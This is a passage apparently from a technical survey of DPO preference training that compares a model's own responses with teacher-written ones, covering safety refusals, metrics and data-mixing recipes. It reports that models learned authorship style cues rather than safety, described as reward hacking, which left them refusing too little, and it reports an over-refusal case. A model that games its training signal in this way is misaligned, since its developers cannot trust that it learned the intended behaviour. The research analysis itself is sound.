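When Tiwari and colleagues doubled the maximum training length from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, DPO without a warm start got worse, most of all for the Qwen models and LFM2.5-1.2B. This would be expected if tiny changes per token are enough to satisfy the loss on long responses. However, the team didn't retune the learning rate or $\beta$ for the longer texts, which may be the real reason.

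Scores also varied widely between repeated evaluations of the same trained model. On 1,319 grade-school problems, Qwen3-4B averaged 80.4% over eight passes after DPO with the larger teacher, with a standard deviation of 11.6 points. After fine-tuning, it averaged 90.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A standard deviation of 11.6 points is much too large to be ordinary sampling noise on that many problems, and the average alone doesn't show this variation.

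### Safety training with a stronger model's answers

The clearest results concern refusals. Wang and colleagues used DPO to train six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons. Each model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, half of them from SafeRLHF. Only the source of the response pairs changed between DPO runs.

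To test the results, they gave each trained model 100 harmful requests from a benchmark called AdvBench. GPT-4o rated the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and every 5 counted as a successful attack. Lower percentages are better:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Llama-3.1-8B | Mean of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | Target model's | 56 | 54 |
| A larger open model's | Target model's | 50 | 55 |
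| Human-preferred, from SafeRLHF | Target model's | 64 | 57 |
| Best from a pool of six small models | Worst from the same pool | 26 | 28 |
| Best from a pool of eleven models | Worst from the same pool | 30 | 22 |
| Human-preferred, from SafeRLHF | Human-rejected, from SafeRLHF | 27 | 26 |
| Target model's best | Target model's worst | 16 | 14 |

All six models had the lowest attack success rate when trained on pairs of their own responses. A rate measured on 100 requests has a standard error of up to 5 points, so some of the narrower gaps could be chance. The gap between training on GPT-4o's answers and on self-generated pairs is 29 to 49 points, depending on the model, which is too large to be chance. Self-generated pairs also did better in runs on 10,000 prompts from another dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

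General ability barely differed between data sources, whose average scores on five standard tests of knowledge and common sense were within 2 points of each other for every target model. This evidence is limited because the general scores come from separate runs on UltraFeedback prompts, and nobody measured both general ability and attack success on the same trained models.

The results also varied by benchmark, which the averages don't show. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 37% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, when trained with GPT-4o's answers as the chosen responses, compared with 43% when trained on self-generated pairs. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, it scored 50% with GPT-4o's answers and 39% with self-generated pairs. All six models did better on TruthfulQA with GPT-4o's answers, so they did learn something useful from the teacher.

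The loss curves for the safety runs look the wrong way round. On pairs with a GPT-4o answer, the loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps and stayed there. On self-generated pairs it remained fairly high and fell slowly. With $L$ for the loss on one pair, the gradient weight is

$$\sigma(-m)=1-e^{-L}$$

so a loss of 0.01 means a weight of about 0.01. At the $\beta$ of 0.1 in these runs, it also means that the gap between the two log-probabilities has already changed by 46. A run of three epochs in batches of eight has 3,750 updates, and nearly all of them came after the pairs had lost most of their weight.

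Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking. In their view, the model learned surface features that distinguish GPT-4o's text from its own, and these were enough to bring the loss down before the model had learned anything about safety. This is plausible because GPT-4o's style is present in every pair, while the reason for refusing varies between requests, so the model learns style much faster from updates shared across pairs.

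The optimiser may have made matters worse. The run used RMSprop, which rescales updates much as Adam does, so if all the pairs saturate together, the model can keep moving in the direction of the small gradients that remain. This is a guess, but plotting the model's distance from the reference model over the run would test it.

### What else could explain the safety results

The self-generated pairs differed from the GPT-4o pairs in labelling as well as authorship. A reward model ranked the target model's samples, whereas GPT-4o's answer was assumed to be better without a check. Training on pairs that the reward model picked from the pool of eleven models, which included GPT-4o, lowered average attack success to 22%, much closer to the 14% for self-generated pairs than to the 54% for unchecked GPT-4o answers. The labelling could therefore explain much of the effect. The design also included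 a version in which the reward model ranked GPT-4o's answers against the target model's. This would have helped to separate the two factors, but its results are missing from the full table of safety results.

That table also has no row for the models before DPO, so readers cannot tell whether hybrid pairs made the models less safe or merely failed to make them safer.

The results also depend on how one counts a successful attack. In the paper's sample answers to a request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, two models trained on hybrid pairs described in general terms what the script should do, included no code, and still got the maximum score of 5. The score therefore measures willingness to comply more than usable harm. A cruder count, which treats any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gives averages of 77% for GPT-4o's answers and 54% for self-generated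 pairs. The pool of eleven models does best by this count, at 36%. Hybrid pairs do badly on both measures, but whether self-generated pairs do better than a well-labelled pool depends on the measure.

Controlling for length, formatting and relevance had little effect. Training on pairs of a human-preferred SafeRLHF answer and the model's own response gave an attack success rate of 51% with no controls, 49% with matched lengths, 60% with formatting removed and 53% with matched relevance. With 100 requests per run, none of these differences clearly exceeds noise.

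The controls show that no single one of these cues accounts for the whole problem. Surface cues could still be the cause, because removing one leaves the others in place, along with unlisted differences in vocabulary and phrasing.

Across the six models and the various data sources, attack success was high when a linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses almost perfectly. It was lowest at moderate separability and rose somewhat when the two were very hard to tell apart, presumably because the labels then contained too little information about safety. High separability is a useful warning sign, but the experiment doesn't establish that it causes higher attack success, because the results come from a handful of recipes that also differ in how they assign labels.

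### The gap inside the pair

Two rows of the safety table both use the response that people preferred in SafeRLHF as the chosen response, but they differ in the rejected response. Attack success for Llama-3.1-8B was 27% when the rejected response also came from SafeRLHF and 64% when it was the model's own. The same substitution raised the rate for all six models, by 27 to 37 percentage points.

This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' conclusion that what matters is how closely the data resemble the model's own output. The substitution made the data more on-policy, but the results got much worse. It also introduced a consistent difference in authorship between the chosen and rejected responses, which looks like a better explanation for the results than how far the data are from the model's own output.

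There are two reasons for caution. First, people had compared the two answers in each original pair, but nobody had compared the preferred answers with the target model's responses, so some of the new labels must be wrong. Second, the models had just been fine-tuned on SafeRLHF, which should have made their own outputs much closer to the original pairs than the pairs' origin suggests.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied the gap between response authors more directly. They started with a preference dataset for the small model OLMo2-1B, in which many models wrote the responses and a language model judged them. They then replaced all the responses with ones from a fixed pair of models in the same family, always labelling the larger model's response as chosen. The target model wrote none of the responses in either dataset.

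Before preference training, OLMo2-1B averaged 38.8% on four benchmarks of instruction-following, truthfulness and mathematics. Training on the original data raised this by 4.8 points, while training on data from a fixed pair of models lowered it by 0.1 points on average across the pairs tested. In similar tests on six other target models, data from many models improved every target on average. Data from one fixed pair, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, made three of the six worse and helped the others little or not at all. Yet models trained on fixed-pair data had higher margins and ranked a larger share of the training pairs correctly.

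Their explanation is a short calculation. Take any feature that a response either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list. Let $p_c$ be the share of the chosen model's responses that have it, and $p_r$ the share of the rejected model's. If the two models write independently, a rule that looks only at this feature picks out the chosen response with accuracy

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

Suppose the larger model uses bullets in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 20%. Then bullets alone predict the label 80% of the time, whatever the quality of the answers. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because new pairs follow the same pattern. Drawing responses from many models can weaken the pattern if the model that uses more bullets isn't always the preferred one.

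A hybrid dataset with a single teacher is a fixed pair in this sense, with the target model as the rejected author. The calculation also shows that a check on the whole dataset can miss patterns within subjects. If the teacher uses more bullets than the target in mathematics and fewer in conversation, bullets may look uninformative overall but still predict the label well within each subject. The model can distinguish mathematics problems from conversation, so it can exploit both patterns. It is therefore better to run the classifier test separately for each type of prompt.

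The original OLMo data used a judge as well as responses from more models, so model diversity can't explain the whole difference. However, when Curci and colleagues added more models but still labelled responses by model size, they recovered part of the difference for most target models. The WRPO results also suggest that using more models helps. With one teacher, WRPO reached a win rate of 48.9%, below the 50.7% of DPO on the model's own responses, and with ten teachers it reached 55.9%. The best answer to each prompt is also better with ten teachers, which probably explains some of the gain.

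An older experiment varied the gap but kept the same teacher. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) built two datasets of hybrid pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from the same 32,000 prompts. GPT-4-turbo answered each prompt from scratch in one dataset and made small improvements to the target model's own answer in the other. The token overlap between chosen and rejected responses was 24% for the fresh answers, 43% for the revisions, and 39% for pairs of the model's own samples. The revisions gave the best results of the study's four datasets. But a revision is closer than a fresh answer to both the rejected response and the target model, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the gap within the pair either.

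*FuseChat-3.0* (2025) describes training a target model on the outputs of several stronger models. The best and worst responses in each pair come from the same source model. The stated aim is to avoid rewarding the target model for a particular style. Using one source per pair removes the difference in authorship, but all the pairs are still off-policy, so the responses are no closer to the target model's own outputs.

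What a model learns from teacher responses depends on how they differ from its own outputs. In the safety experiments, training on hybrid pairs produced models that refused too little. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, training on human-written refusals made the model refuse too much. Every chosen response was a refusal, so refusing was an easy way to tell chosen from rejected. Both results fit a loss that rewards the most consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses, whether or not that difference is the one the developer cares about.

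### Accuracy on held-out pairs

A common safeguard is to keep some preference pairs out of training and check how often the model's implicit reward is higher for the chosen response. This shows when a model has memorised its training pairs, but not when it has wrongly learned to favour the teacher's style, because that style is just as recognisable in the held-out pairs.

He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, compared accuracy on held-out preference pairs with the quality of the model's own responses. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, ran DPO on the human-labelled pairs, and had GPT-5.2 compare the resulting model's responses with those of the fine-tuned starting model. As the KL divergence from the starting model increased, accuracy kept improving, while the win rate peaked and then fell. In a reinforcement learning run on the same data, the learned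 reward and the win rate both rose over the range they tested.

How far the win rate falls depends on the settings. In the tuned DPO run, it peaked at 84.7% and ended at 84.4%, a negligible decline given that three runs with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Larger falls happen when the model has moved further from its reference, which a low $\beta$ allows. This makes $\beta$ hard to choose for teacher data, because the low values that prevent early saturation also allow this drift.

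HH-RLHF contains no responses from a modern teacher, so this is evidence about off-policy data in general. The evidence is also mixed, since offline DPO had a win rate of 84.3% on the same dataset, compared with 81.7% for online DPO, which trained on the model's own new samples. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses beforehand may have helped offline DPO, and online DPO relied on a learned reward model for its labels.

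A model can also improve without its accuracy rising. When He and colleagues varied the amount of training data, accuracy levelled off at about half of the dataset, but the win rate kept rising well beyond that. Yang and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they trained with WRPO on hybrid pairs. As they increased the final weight on the teacher's response from 0.1 to 0.9, held-out accuracy rose, while the AlpacaEval win rate fell and then recovered. Accuracy measures how well a model ranks two finished texts, but its users need it to write good ones.

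### What to log during a run

The usual training dashboard shows the loss, the margin and the accuracy, which are the three numbers that looked best in the failed runs. The following are more useful, especially if the log keeps hybrid pairs, teacher pairs and on-policy pairs separate:

| What to log | Warning sign | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses, separately and per token | The margin grows while the chosen response stays flat or falls | The model is only suppressing the rejected response |
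| Margin divided by $\beta$ | It grows several times faster on hybrid pairs than on on-policy pairs | An easy difference between authors is driving the updates |
| Share of pairs with a gradient weight below 0.1 (a margin above 2.2) | Most hybrid pairs get there early in the first epoch | The remaining steps will teach little from them |
| KL divergence from the reference model, on new samples | It keeps rising after the win rate has stopped | The model is drifting without getting better |
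| Win rate of new samples against the starting model | It falls while held-out accuracy rises | The model ranks texts better than it writes them |
| Refusals of harmful and of harmless requests | Either rate moves sharply | The model has learned a shortcut involving refusals |
| Spread between repeated evaluations | It is much wider than for the starting model | An average score is hiding erratic behaviour |

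The cut-off of 0.1 is arbitrary. A few hundred fixed prompts are enough to show a large change in any of the last four rows, but only if they include kinds of requests that the preference data don't cover.

Several of these signs are only meaningful when compared with a short control run on the model's own responses, using the same prompts, judge and settings. For example, a margin of 1.0 at $\beta=0.01$ is five times the 0.2 that on-policy pairs reach, though it looks modest on its own. It also helps to save checkpoints often and choose between them by sample quality, because the checkpoint with the lowest loss may come well after the model was at its best.

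## Choosing between teacher responses and the model's own

When both responses in a pair come from the target model, the data stay close to what it normally writes, but the chosen response is always something it could already produce. Suppose the model solves a problem in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, and a developer samples $n$ responses. A pair needs at least one correct and one incorrect response, and the chance of getting both is

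$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

With eight samples, the chance of at least one correct answer is 94% if the model's success rate per sample is $p=0.3$, but only 8% at $p=0.01$ and 0.8% at $p=0.001$. Most of the hardest problems are therefore missing from the preference data. A teacher can supply correct answers to them and approaches that the model rarely tries, but its responses differ more from the model's own outputs.

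### Two rounds of training on three models

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, compared the two sources. They trained three models with DPO for two rounds. Each round used either off-policy pairs from UltraFeedback or pairs the current model had just written. PairRM labelled both kinds. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through RLHF. The other two models, an early version of Zephyr and the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2, had only had supervised fine-tuning. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

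| Preference data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct always gained more from its own responses. Zephyr gained more from off-policy pairs at first, but once it had trained on them, its own responses added another 12.5 points. Training in the reverse order left it 11 points lower. No schedule helped Phi-2 much. A win rate of 6% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so most of the differences between Phi-2's results could be noise.

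Part of Zephyr's early gain may have come from learning to write longer answers. Before preference training, its answers averaged 824 characters. The off-policy round raised this to 1,903, whereas a round on its own responses raised it only to 1,278. A model that writes very short answers can't easily learn to write full ones by comparing its own short answers. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for length, but not for the useful content that a longer answer has room for.

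### Two stages of alignment

Sun and colleagues explain the results by assuming that alignment has two stages. In the *preference injection* stage, the model rarely produces anything that the judge would score highly, so it needs varied examples. In the *preference fine-tuning* stage, it already produces good responses, and data quality matters more than variety. On this view, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was in the fine-tuning stage from the start, Phi-2 never left the injection stage, and Zephyr moved from injection to fine-tuning during its off-policy round.

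Zephyr was also trained on a third dataset, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written both responses in each pair, to separate the effect of variety from that of authorship. GPT-4-turbo preferred a random response from this set to the chosen UltraFeedback response 59% of the time. In the first round, the Llama pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 5.6 for its own responses and 12.7 for UltraFeedback. In a second round, after a first on UltraFeedback, the Llama pairs added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback and 12.5 for Zephyr's own responses.

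So the first-round result didn't depend on whether the data were on-policy. Zephyr improved less when trained on pairs of samples from one model, whichever model it was, than on pairs of responses from different models. In the second round, training on Zephyr's own pairs beat training on Llama's by 4 points. This is a fairer estimate of the benefit of on-policy data, since both datasets pair two samples from a single model.

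The evidence for variety itself is weaker. Sun and colleagues measure variety by the average difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. This difference is a poor guide to how different two texts are, and positive and negative values cancel in the average. The two off-policy datasets also differ in quality and range of styles.

### A test to run before training

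Sun and colleagues also propose a *boundary test*, which estimates a model's stage and so decides which data to use next:

1. Take some prompts that already have a pair of off-policy responses. (They used 2,000.)
2. Sample two responses to each prompt from the current model.
3. Have the judge compare each of the model's responses with each off-policy one, which makes four comparisons per prompt.
4. If the model's own responses win more than half of the comparisons, train on those. Otherwise, train on the off-policy pairs.

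The test costs about 3.2% as much as one epoch of DPO on the full dataset.

The argument for it starts from an ideal distribution $\pi_G$, which the judge's preferences define through

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\log\pi_G(y_1\mid x)-\log\pi_G(y_2\mid x)\big)$$

Under Bradley-Terry, $\pi_G(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. Nobody can sample from $\pi_G$, but one can ask whether the model's distribution or the off-policy one ranks pairs more as $\pi_G$ does. Sun and colleagues assume that each distribution gives its own samples a higher probability than the other's samples. The target models did so in 84% to 97% of comparisons. If a distribution always ranks its own samples first, it agrees with the judge exactly when the judge also prefers those samples, so comparing the two distributions reduces to computing a win rate.

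After all this, the test measures only which responses the judge likes better. It contains no measure of variety, although variety is supposed to be what a model in the injection stage needs. (The printed formula for the score is also upside down. The results make sense only if the score is the share of comparisons that the model's own responses won.)

The stages alone describe results rather than predict them, because the evidence that a model is in a given stage is that one kind of data worked better. The test does make a prediction, since its score is available before the training round. With DPO, it picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases, from three starting points for each of five models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the cases are far from independent. For four of the five models, the same source won from every starting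 point. The better source changed only for Zephyr, and the test got two of its three cases right.

In the case it got wrong, Zephyr had just trained on its own responses. Its new samples won 58% of comparisons, yet training on off-policy pairs then added 8.5 points, while training on its own added only 5.5. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the quality of Zephyr's responses, which won only 46% of the time when GPT-4-turbo compared them with the chosen UltraFeedback responses. Comparing with the chosen responses alone would be a stricter test, because the 58% also counts wins over the rejected ones. It would also make sense to use the same judge as the final evaluation.

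The score also doesn't show whether training will help. Pythia-6.9B got worse in the first round with either source of responses. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own responses after an off-policy round, using the SLiC-HF preference loss instead of DPO. Its win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7%, even though its own responses had won 66% of the comparisons beforehand.

A bigger problem for a developer with a strong modern teacher is that the test would nearly always favour the teacher's responses, however much they differed from the target model's own. UltraFeedback's responses come from 2023 models, many of them weak, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct could beat them. But hardly any small model would win half of its comparisons with a current frontier model.

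### Mathematics, code and open-ended requests

The best source may also depend on the task. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with either the dataset's responses or the model's own, and used the same reward model to label both. On AlpacaEval, training on the model's own responses gave a win rate 5.7 points higher on mathematics prompts and 7.0 points higher on coding, but 2.9 points lower on creative writing and 3.3 points lower on requests for recommendations.

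This is plausible, because a story or a recommendation can benefit from ideas that the model wouldn't have had, but the evidence is thin. Even a category with 200 of the 805 prompts would have a standard error of about 3 points, which is as large as the deficits on open-ended requests. A win rate against GPT-4-turbo also doesn't measure whether the mathematics is right. Teachers can help in mathematics too, since most of the small models that Tiwari and colleagues trained on teacher solutions got better at it.

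Li and Khashabi's remedy is to take half of the pairs from each source and change nothing else. The training set is a union of two datasets, so the two responses in a pair still come from the same source. They tried it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the supervised stage of Tülu 3, an open training recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024. These are the AlpacaEval win rates with UltraFeedback prompts and equal numbers of pairs:

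| Preference data | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 24.4 |
| Off-policy | 14.2 | 27.9 |
| Own | 15.2 | 27.3 |
| Half of each | 20.6 | 29.4 |

The average gain of 6.03 points over using a single source, given in the abstract, is for Tülu-3-8B-SFT alone, over two sets of prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the average gain is 3.0 points. An even split also did better than the other proportions tested.

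Making the model's own samples more varied did not work as well as using outside responses. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 3 lowered Llama's win rate from 26.9% to 26.2%, and prompting the model for diverse answers lowered it to 21.4%. In both cases the extra variety came with worse answers.

Li and Khashabi also trained on subsets of UltraFeedback. When they kept 40% of the data or less, selecting the pairs with the highest total reward gave better results than selecting the pairs most likely under the target model. This may not show that quality matters more than closeness, because they measured closeness by total log-probability, which favours short responses. Selecting by mean token log-likelihood might have done better. Mixing the best 40% of UltraFeedback with an equal number of on-policy pairs improved on the unfiltered mixture.

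### Letting either response win

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, ranked outside responses against the model's own, which Li and Khashabi's mixture does not require. For each prompt, they took four responses from Tülu-3-8B-SFT and four from other models, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored them from 0 to 9. They then built pairs in several ways, keeping the distribution of score gaps the same. Pairing one of the model's own responses with each of the four outside responses beat purely off-policy pairs by 1.38 points and purely on-policy pairs by 2.56, averaged over their benchmarks.

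Every pair in the best dataset therefore set an outside response against the model's own, yet hybrid pairs did badly in the safety experiments. The most important difference is probably that GPT-4o's answer always won there, whereas in AIR either response could win. He, Zhang and colleagues tested this by fixing the roles while keeping the same share of responses from each source:

| Pairs | ArenaHard | WildBench | LiveBench | Average |
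|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 13.8 | 12.5 | 24.3 | 16.9 |
| Either response can win | 34.7 | 28.0 | 25.5 | 29.4 |
| Own always chosen, outside rejected | 27.6 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 23.4 |
| Outside always chosen, own rejected | 15.9 | 12.4 | 19.3 | 15.9 |

In the last row, the scores on ArenaHard and WildBench, which test open-ended requests, are almost the same as the starting model's, and only the LiveBench score is lower, by 5 points. The data appears to have taught the model almost nothing about chat and damaged some other abilities, so calling the result a catastrophic collapse, as they do, overstates it. Similarly, in the WRPO ablation, DPO on hybrid pairs seems to have left the model about where it started.

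When one source is always chosen and the other always rejected, the model can lower the loss by learning to tell the two sources apart. This is true whichever source is chosen, but the model trained with its own responses always chosen scored 7.5 points higher, so the direction of the preference matters too. Rewarding the model's own text keeps it near its starting point, whereas penalising that text lowers the probability of everything the model normally writes.

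Using a judge isn't enough if the teacher and the model always have the same roles in a pair. A reward model picked the teacher answers for WRPO's hybrid pairs, but you could still tell which answer was labelled as preferred from which model wrote it. WPO's mixed pool doesn't fix the roles, because the judge can choose one of the model's own answers over GPT-4-turbo's. Zhou and colleagues got better results with this mixture than with either source alone.

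The size of the score gap may also explain part of the difference. In AIR, gaps of 2 or 3 gave better models than gaps of 1 (by 1.3 points) or of 4 and above (by 5.4 points). If a developer always pairs the best teacher answer with the model's worst, surface cues will tend to be enough to tell the two apart. AIR's outside responses also came from many models, not from a single teacher. Its benchmarks don't measure refusals, so we can't tell from them whether open roles prevent the harm to safety.

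When He, Zhang and colleagues built up the final AIR recipe step by step, adding mixed pairs raised the average by 0.65 points, less than the 1.36 points gained earlier by requiring the responses to have high scores.

### Fixed roles with fresh rejected responses

Pan and colleagues got a very different result with fixed roles. They also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. The chosen response was always the best one in the dataset and the rejected response was always one of the model's own, but they generated new rejected responses as the model changed. With UltraFeedback prompts, this raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 12.7% to 37.6%, and no score on their four other benchmarks fell by more than 0.1 points.

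They explain this with a standard identity. The probabilities of all responses sum to one, so the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the model's own samples is zero. While the margins are small and every weight is near one half, the rejected half of the DPO gradient averages out. What remains is approximately

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]+\frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

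The first term is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, and the second is a mild KL penalty. As this predicts, plain supervised fine-tuning on the same responses reached 35.8% on AlpacaEval and scored within a point of online DPO on all the other benchmarks.

The argument requires fresh samples from the current model. In an offline dataset, the rejected responses come from the model as it was before training. Once training has changed the model, their gradients no longer average to zero, and further steps lower the probability of text that the model has already stopped producing. Fresh samples also prevent the model from widening the margin in this way, because their average implicit reward is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which can't be negative. This may be why fixed roles worked here and failed in AIR, although the two studies also used different chosen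 responses and different benchmarks.

If the teacher's answer will win every comparison, supervised fine-tuning on that answer gives most of the benefit of preference optimisation without sampling from the target model.

A small share of the model's own responses can also help in an otherwise off-policy dataset. When Pan and colleagues used the model's own rejected responses in 10% of the data, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% where the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% where they were poor. Using 20% gave no further gain. They didn't test higher shares, and they warn, citing Tülu 3 among other sources, that too much on-policy data can make training unstable.

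### Quality or contrast

Pan and colleagues argue that a developer who can improve only one thing about a preference pair should improve the quality of the chosen response rather than widen the gap between the two responses. They used reward-model scores to vary quality and gap separately. With the gap held at about 3.5 in reward, better chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 24.3% to 33.0%. With the same chosen responses, widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 raised it only from 31.6% to 33.0%. They also caution against expecting DPO to produce a model whose responses are much better than the chosen ones.

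*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that a model can learn from the difference in quality within a pair, the *delta*, even when both responses are worse than its own. In the simplest experiment, the "better" response was the one with more bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used 5.9 headings per response on average. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4, but DPO on pairs in which three headings were preferred to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word made a heading.

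The experiment shows that DPO can push a model far beyond both examples in the direction that separates them. It could amplify a trivial difference between two authors' styles in the same way.

Geng and colleagues then tested the idea on Tülu 3, a full training recipe that had used 271,000 prompts, answers from strong models such as Qwen-2.5-72B, and about $10,000 worth of scoring by GPT-4o. They kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but always labelled an answer from Qwen-2.5-3B as better than one from Qwen-2.5-1.5B. The model's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 data gave 63.0, and Qwen-2.5-3B itself scored 57.5.

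According to He, Zhang and colleagues, the Tülu 3 developers found that the choice of language model as judge made little difference. Here no judge was needed. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on its labels gave an average of 62.9.

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where each model is a vector and its accuracy depends on its angle to the true vector. Let $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ be the cosine similarities to the truth of the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. With enough dimensions and a suitable length of training, the student very probably improves if

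$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0 N$$

where $N$ measures how far the difference between the two teachers points in the direction of the student's existing errors. For most pairs of teachers in a high-dimensional space, $N$ is close to zero, so any gap between them helps. Two real models from one family aren't random vectors, however, and they may differ in style in the same way on every prompt.

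Curci and colleagues make this objection, and their own runs with fixed pairs of models mostly failed. Surface cues distinguished the chosen responses in those pairs from the rejected ones. Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of cases. On grade-school mathematics prompts, a classifier given only formatting, such as bold text and hash marks, scored a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another.

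Using nine models sorted into three tiers by benchmark results raised the average gain from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2-1.5B and from 0.82 to 2.00 points for Gemma2-2B. It did not raise the average gain for Mistral-7B.

It isn't clear why the same method matched a judged dataset in one study and failed in the other. The size of the target model doesn't obviously explain it, since Curci and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion parameters. Perhaps the small Qwen 2.5 models differ less in style than the pairs that failed. A developer can use the classifier test to check how much any two models differ in style. The developers of *Olmo 3* (2025), a later series of open models, used both pairs labelled by model size and pairs labelled by a judge, and found, according to Curci and colleagues, that the two complemented each other.

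Pan and Geng both find that widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses soon stops helping. Across 21 combinations of Qwen 2.5 models, Geng and colleagues saw gains level off once GPT-4o rated the chosen responses about 0.55 points higher than the rejected ones on a five-point scale.

Findings differ on how much the quality of the chosen response matters once it reaches the target model's own level. Geng and colleagues found little further benefit. In AIR, however, pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or 9 beat pairs where it scored 6 or less by 9.35 points, even though the score gaps between chosen and rejected responses were the same. The choice of benchmarks may explain some of the difference. In Pan's comparison, better chosen responses added 8.7 points on AlpacaEval but only 0.7 on grade-school mathematics, and Geng's average includes many tests of knowledge, reasoning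 and code. Benchmarks can't explain all of it, because Geng's pairs from small Qwen models also beat the Tülu 3 data on AlpacaEval, by 36.1% to 32.8%.

Only two of the 21 combinations made the model worse than before training. In both, the chosen response came from Qwen-2.5-72B and the rejected one from another large model, with 32 or 14 billion parameters. The log-probabilities of both responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that penalising responses much better than the target model's own suppresses good behaviour. The chosen responses also came from a strong outside model and were only slightly better than the rejected ones, so these pairs may have had the drawbacks of text unlike the model's own without much training signal to compensate.

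### An order in which to decide

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and much of it from chat benchmarks with a language model as judge. For a similar model, it supports starting with the closest source and moving further away only when that source runs out:

1. Sample about eight responses per prompt from the target model and score them. Where a prompt yields both good and bad responses, use those as the pair. For safety data this is the best-supported choice, as long as the two responses aren't both refusals.
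2. Where the samples are all poor, have a judge compare them with the teacher's responses, separately for each type of task. If the judge doesn't clearly prefer the teacher's, they add distance without improving the data.
3. If each side wins a fair share of comparisons, pool the responses and let the judge decide which one is chosen. Make sure the chosen response is good before trying to widen the gap. Half outside data is a reasonable first mixture, and the classifier test will show whether authorship still predicts the label.
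4. If the teacher wins almost every time, the roles can't be open. Use supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's responses, then sample from the new model and go back to the first step. This resembles the order that worked best for Zephyr, although its first round used DPO.
5. If there is no money for a judge, prefer a larger model's responses to a smaller one's. Draw on several such pairs of models, avoid pairs in which both are far stronger than the target, and compare a short training run with the starting model before paying for a long one.

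## Bringing teacher responses closer before preference training

When the target model can't produce a good answer to a prompt, a developer may still want the teacher's answer in the preference data. To reduce the mismatch, the developer can often choose among several teacher responses, edit them, or change the model before DPO begins, without changing the DPO loss.

Even a partial reduction in the mismatch can help a lot. In the running example, the target model gives the teacher's response a log-probability of −120 and its own response −40. If the developer finds an equally good teacher response that starts at −80, then at $\beta=0.1$ and under the same simplifying assumptions as before, DPO would raise it to −40 in about one fiftieth of the time the original would take, because the gradient weight fades exponentially as the margin grows. If the teacher response is better than the model's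 own by 3 units of reward, the log-probability gap that remains at the ideal optimum also shrinks, from 50 to 10.

### Choosing the closest response

Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, describe a selection method called GRAPE. They designed it for supervised fine-tuning, but the same steps work for picking a chosen response:

1. For each prompt, collect responses from several models, or from existing datasets that share the prompt.
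2. Where there is a way to check answers, discard the wrong ones.
3. Run the target model over each remaining response and compute its likelihood.
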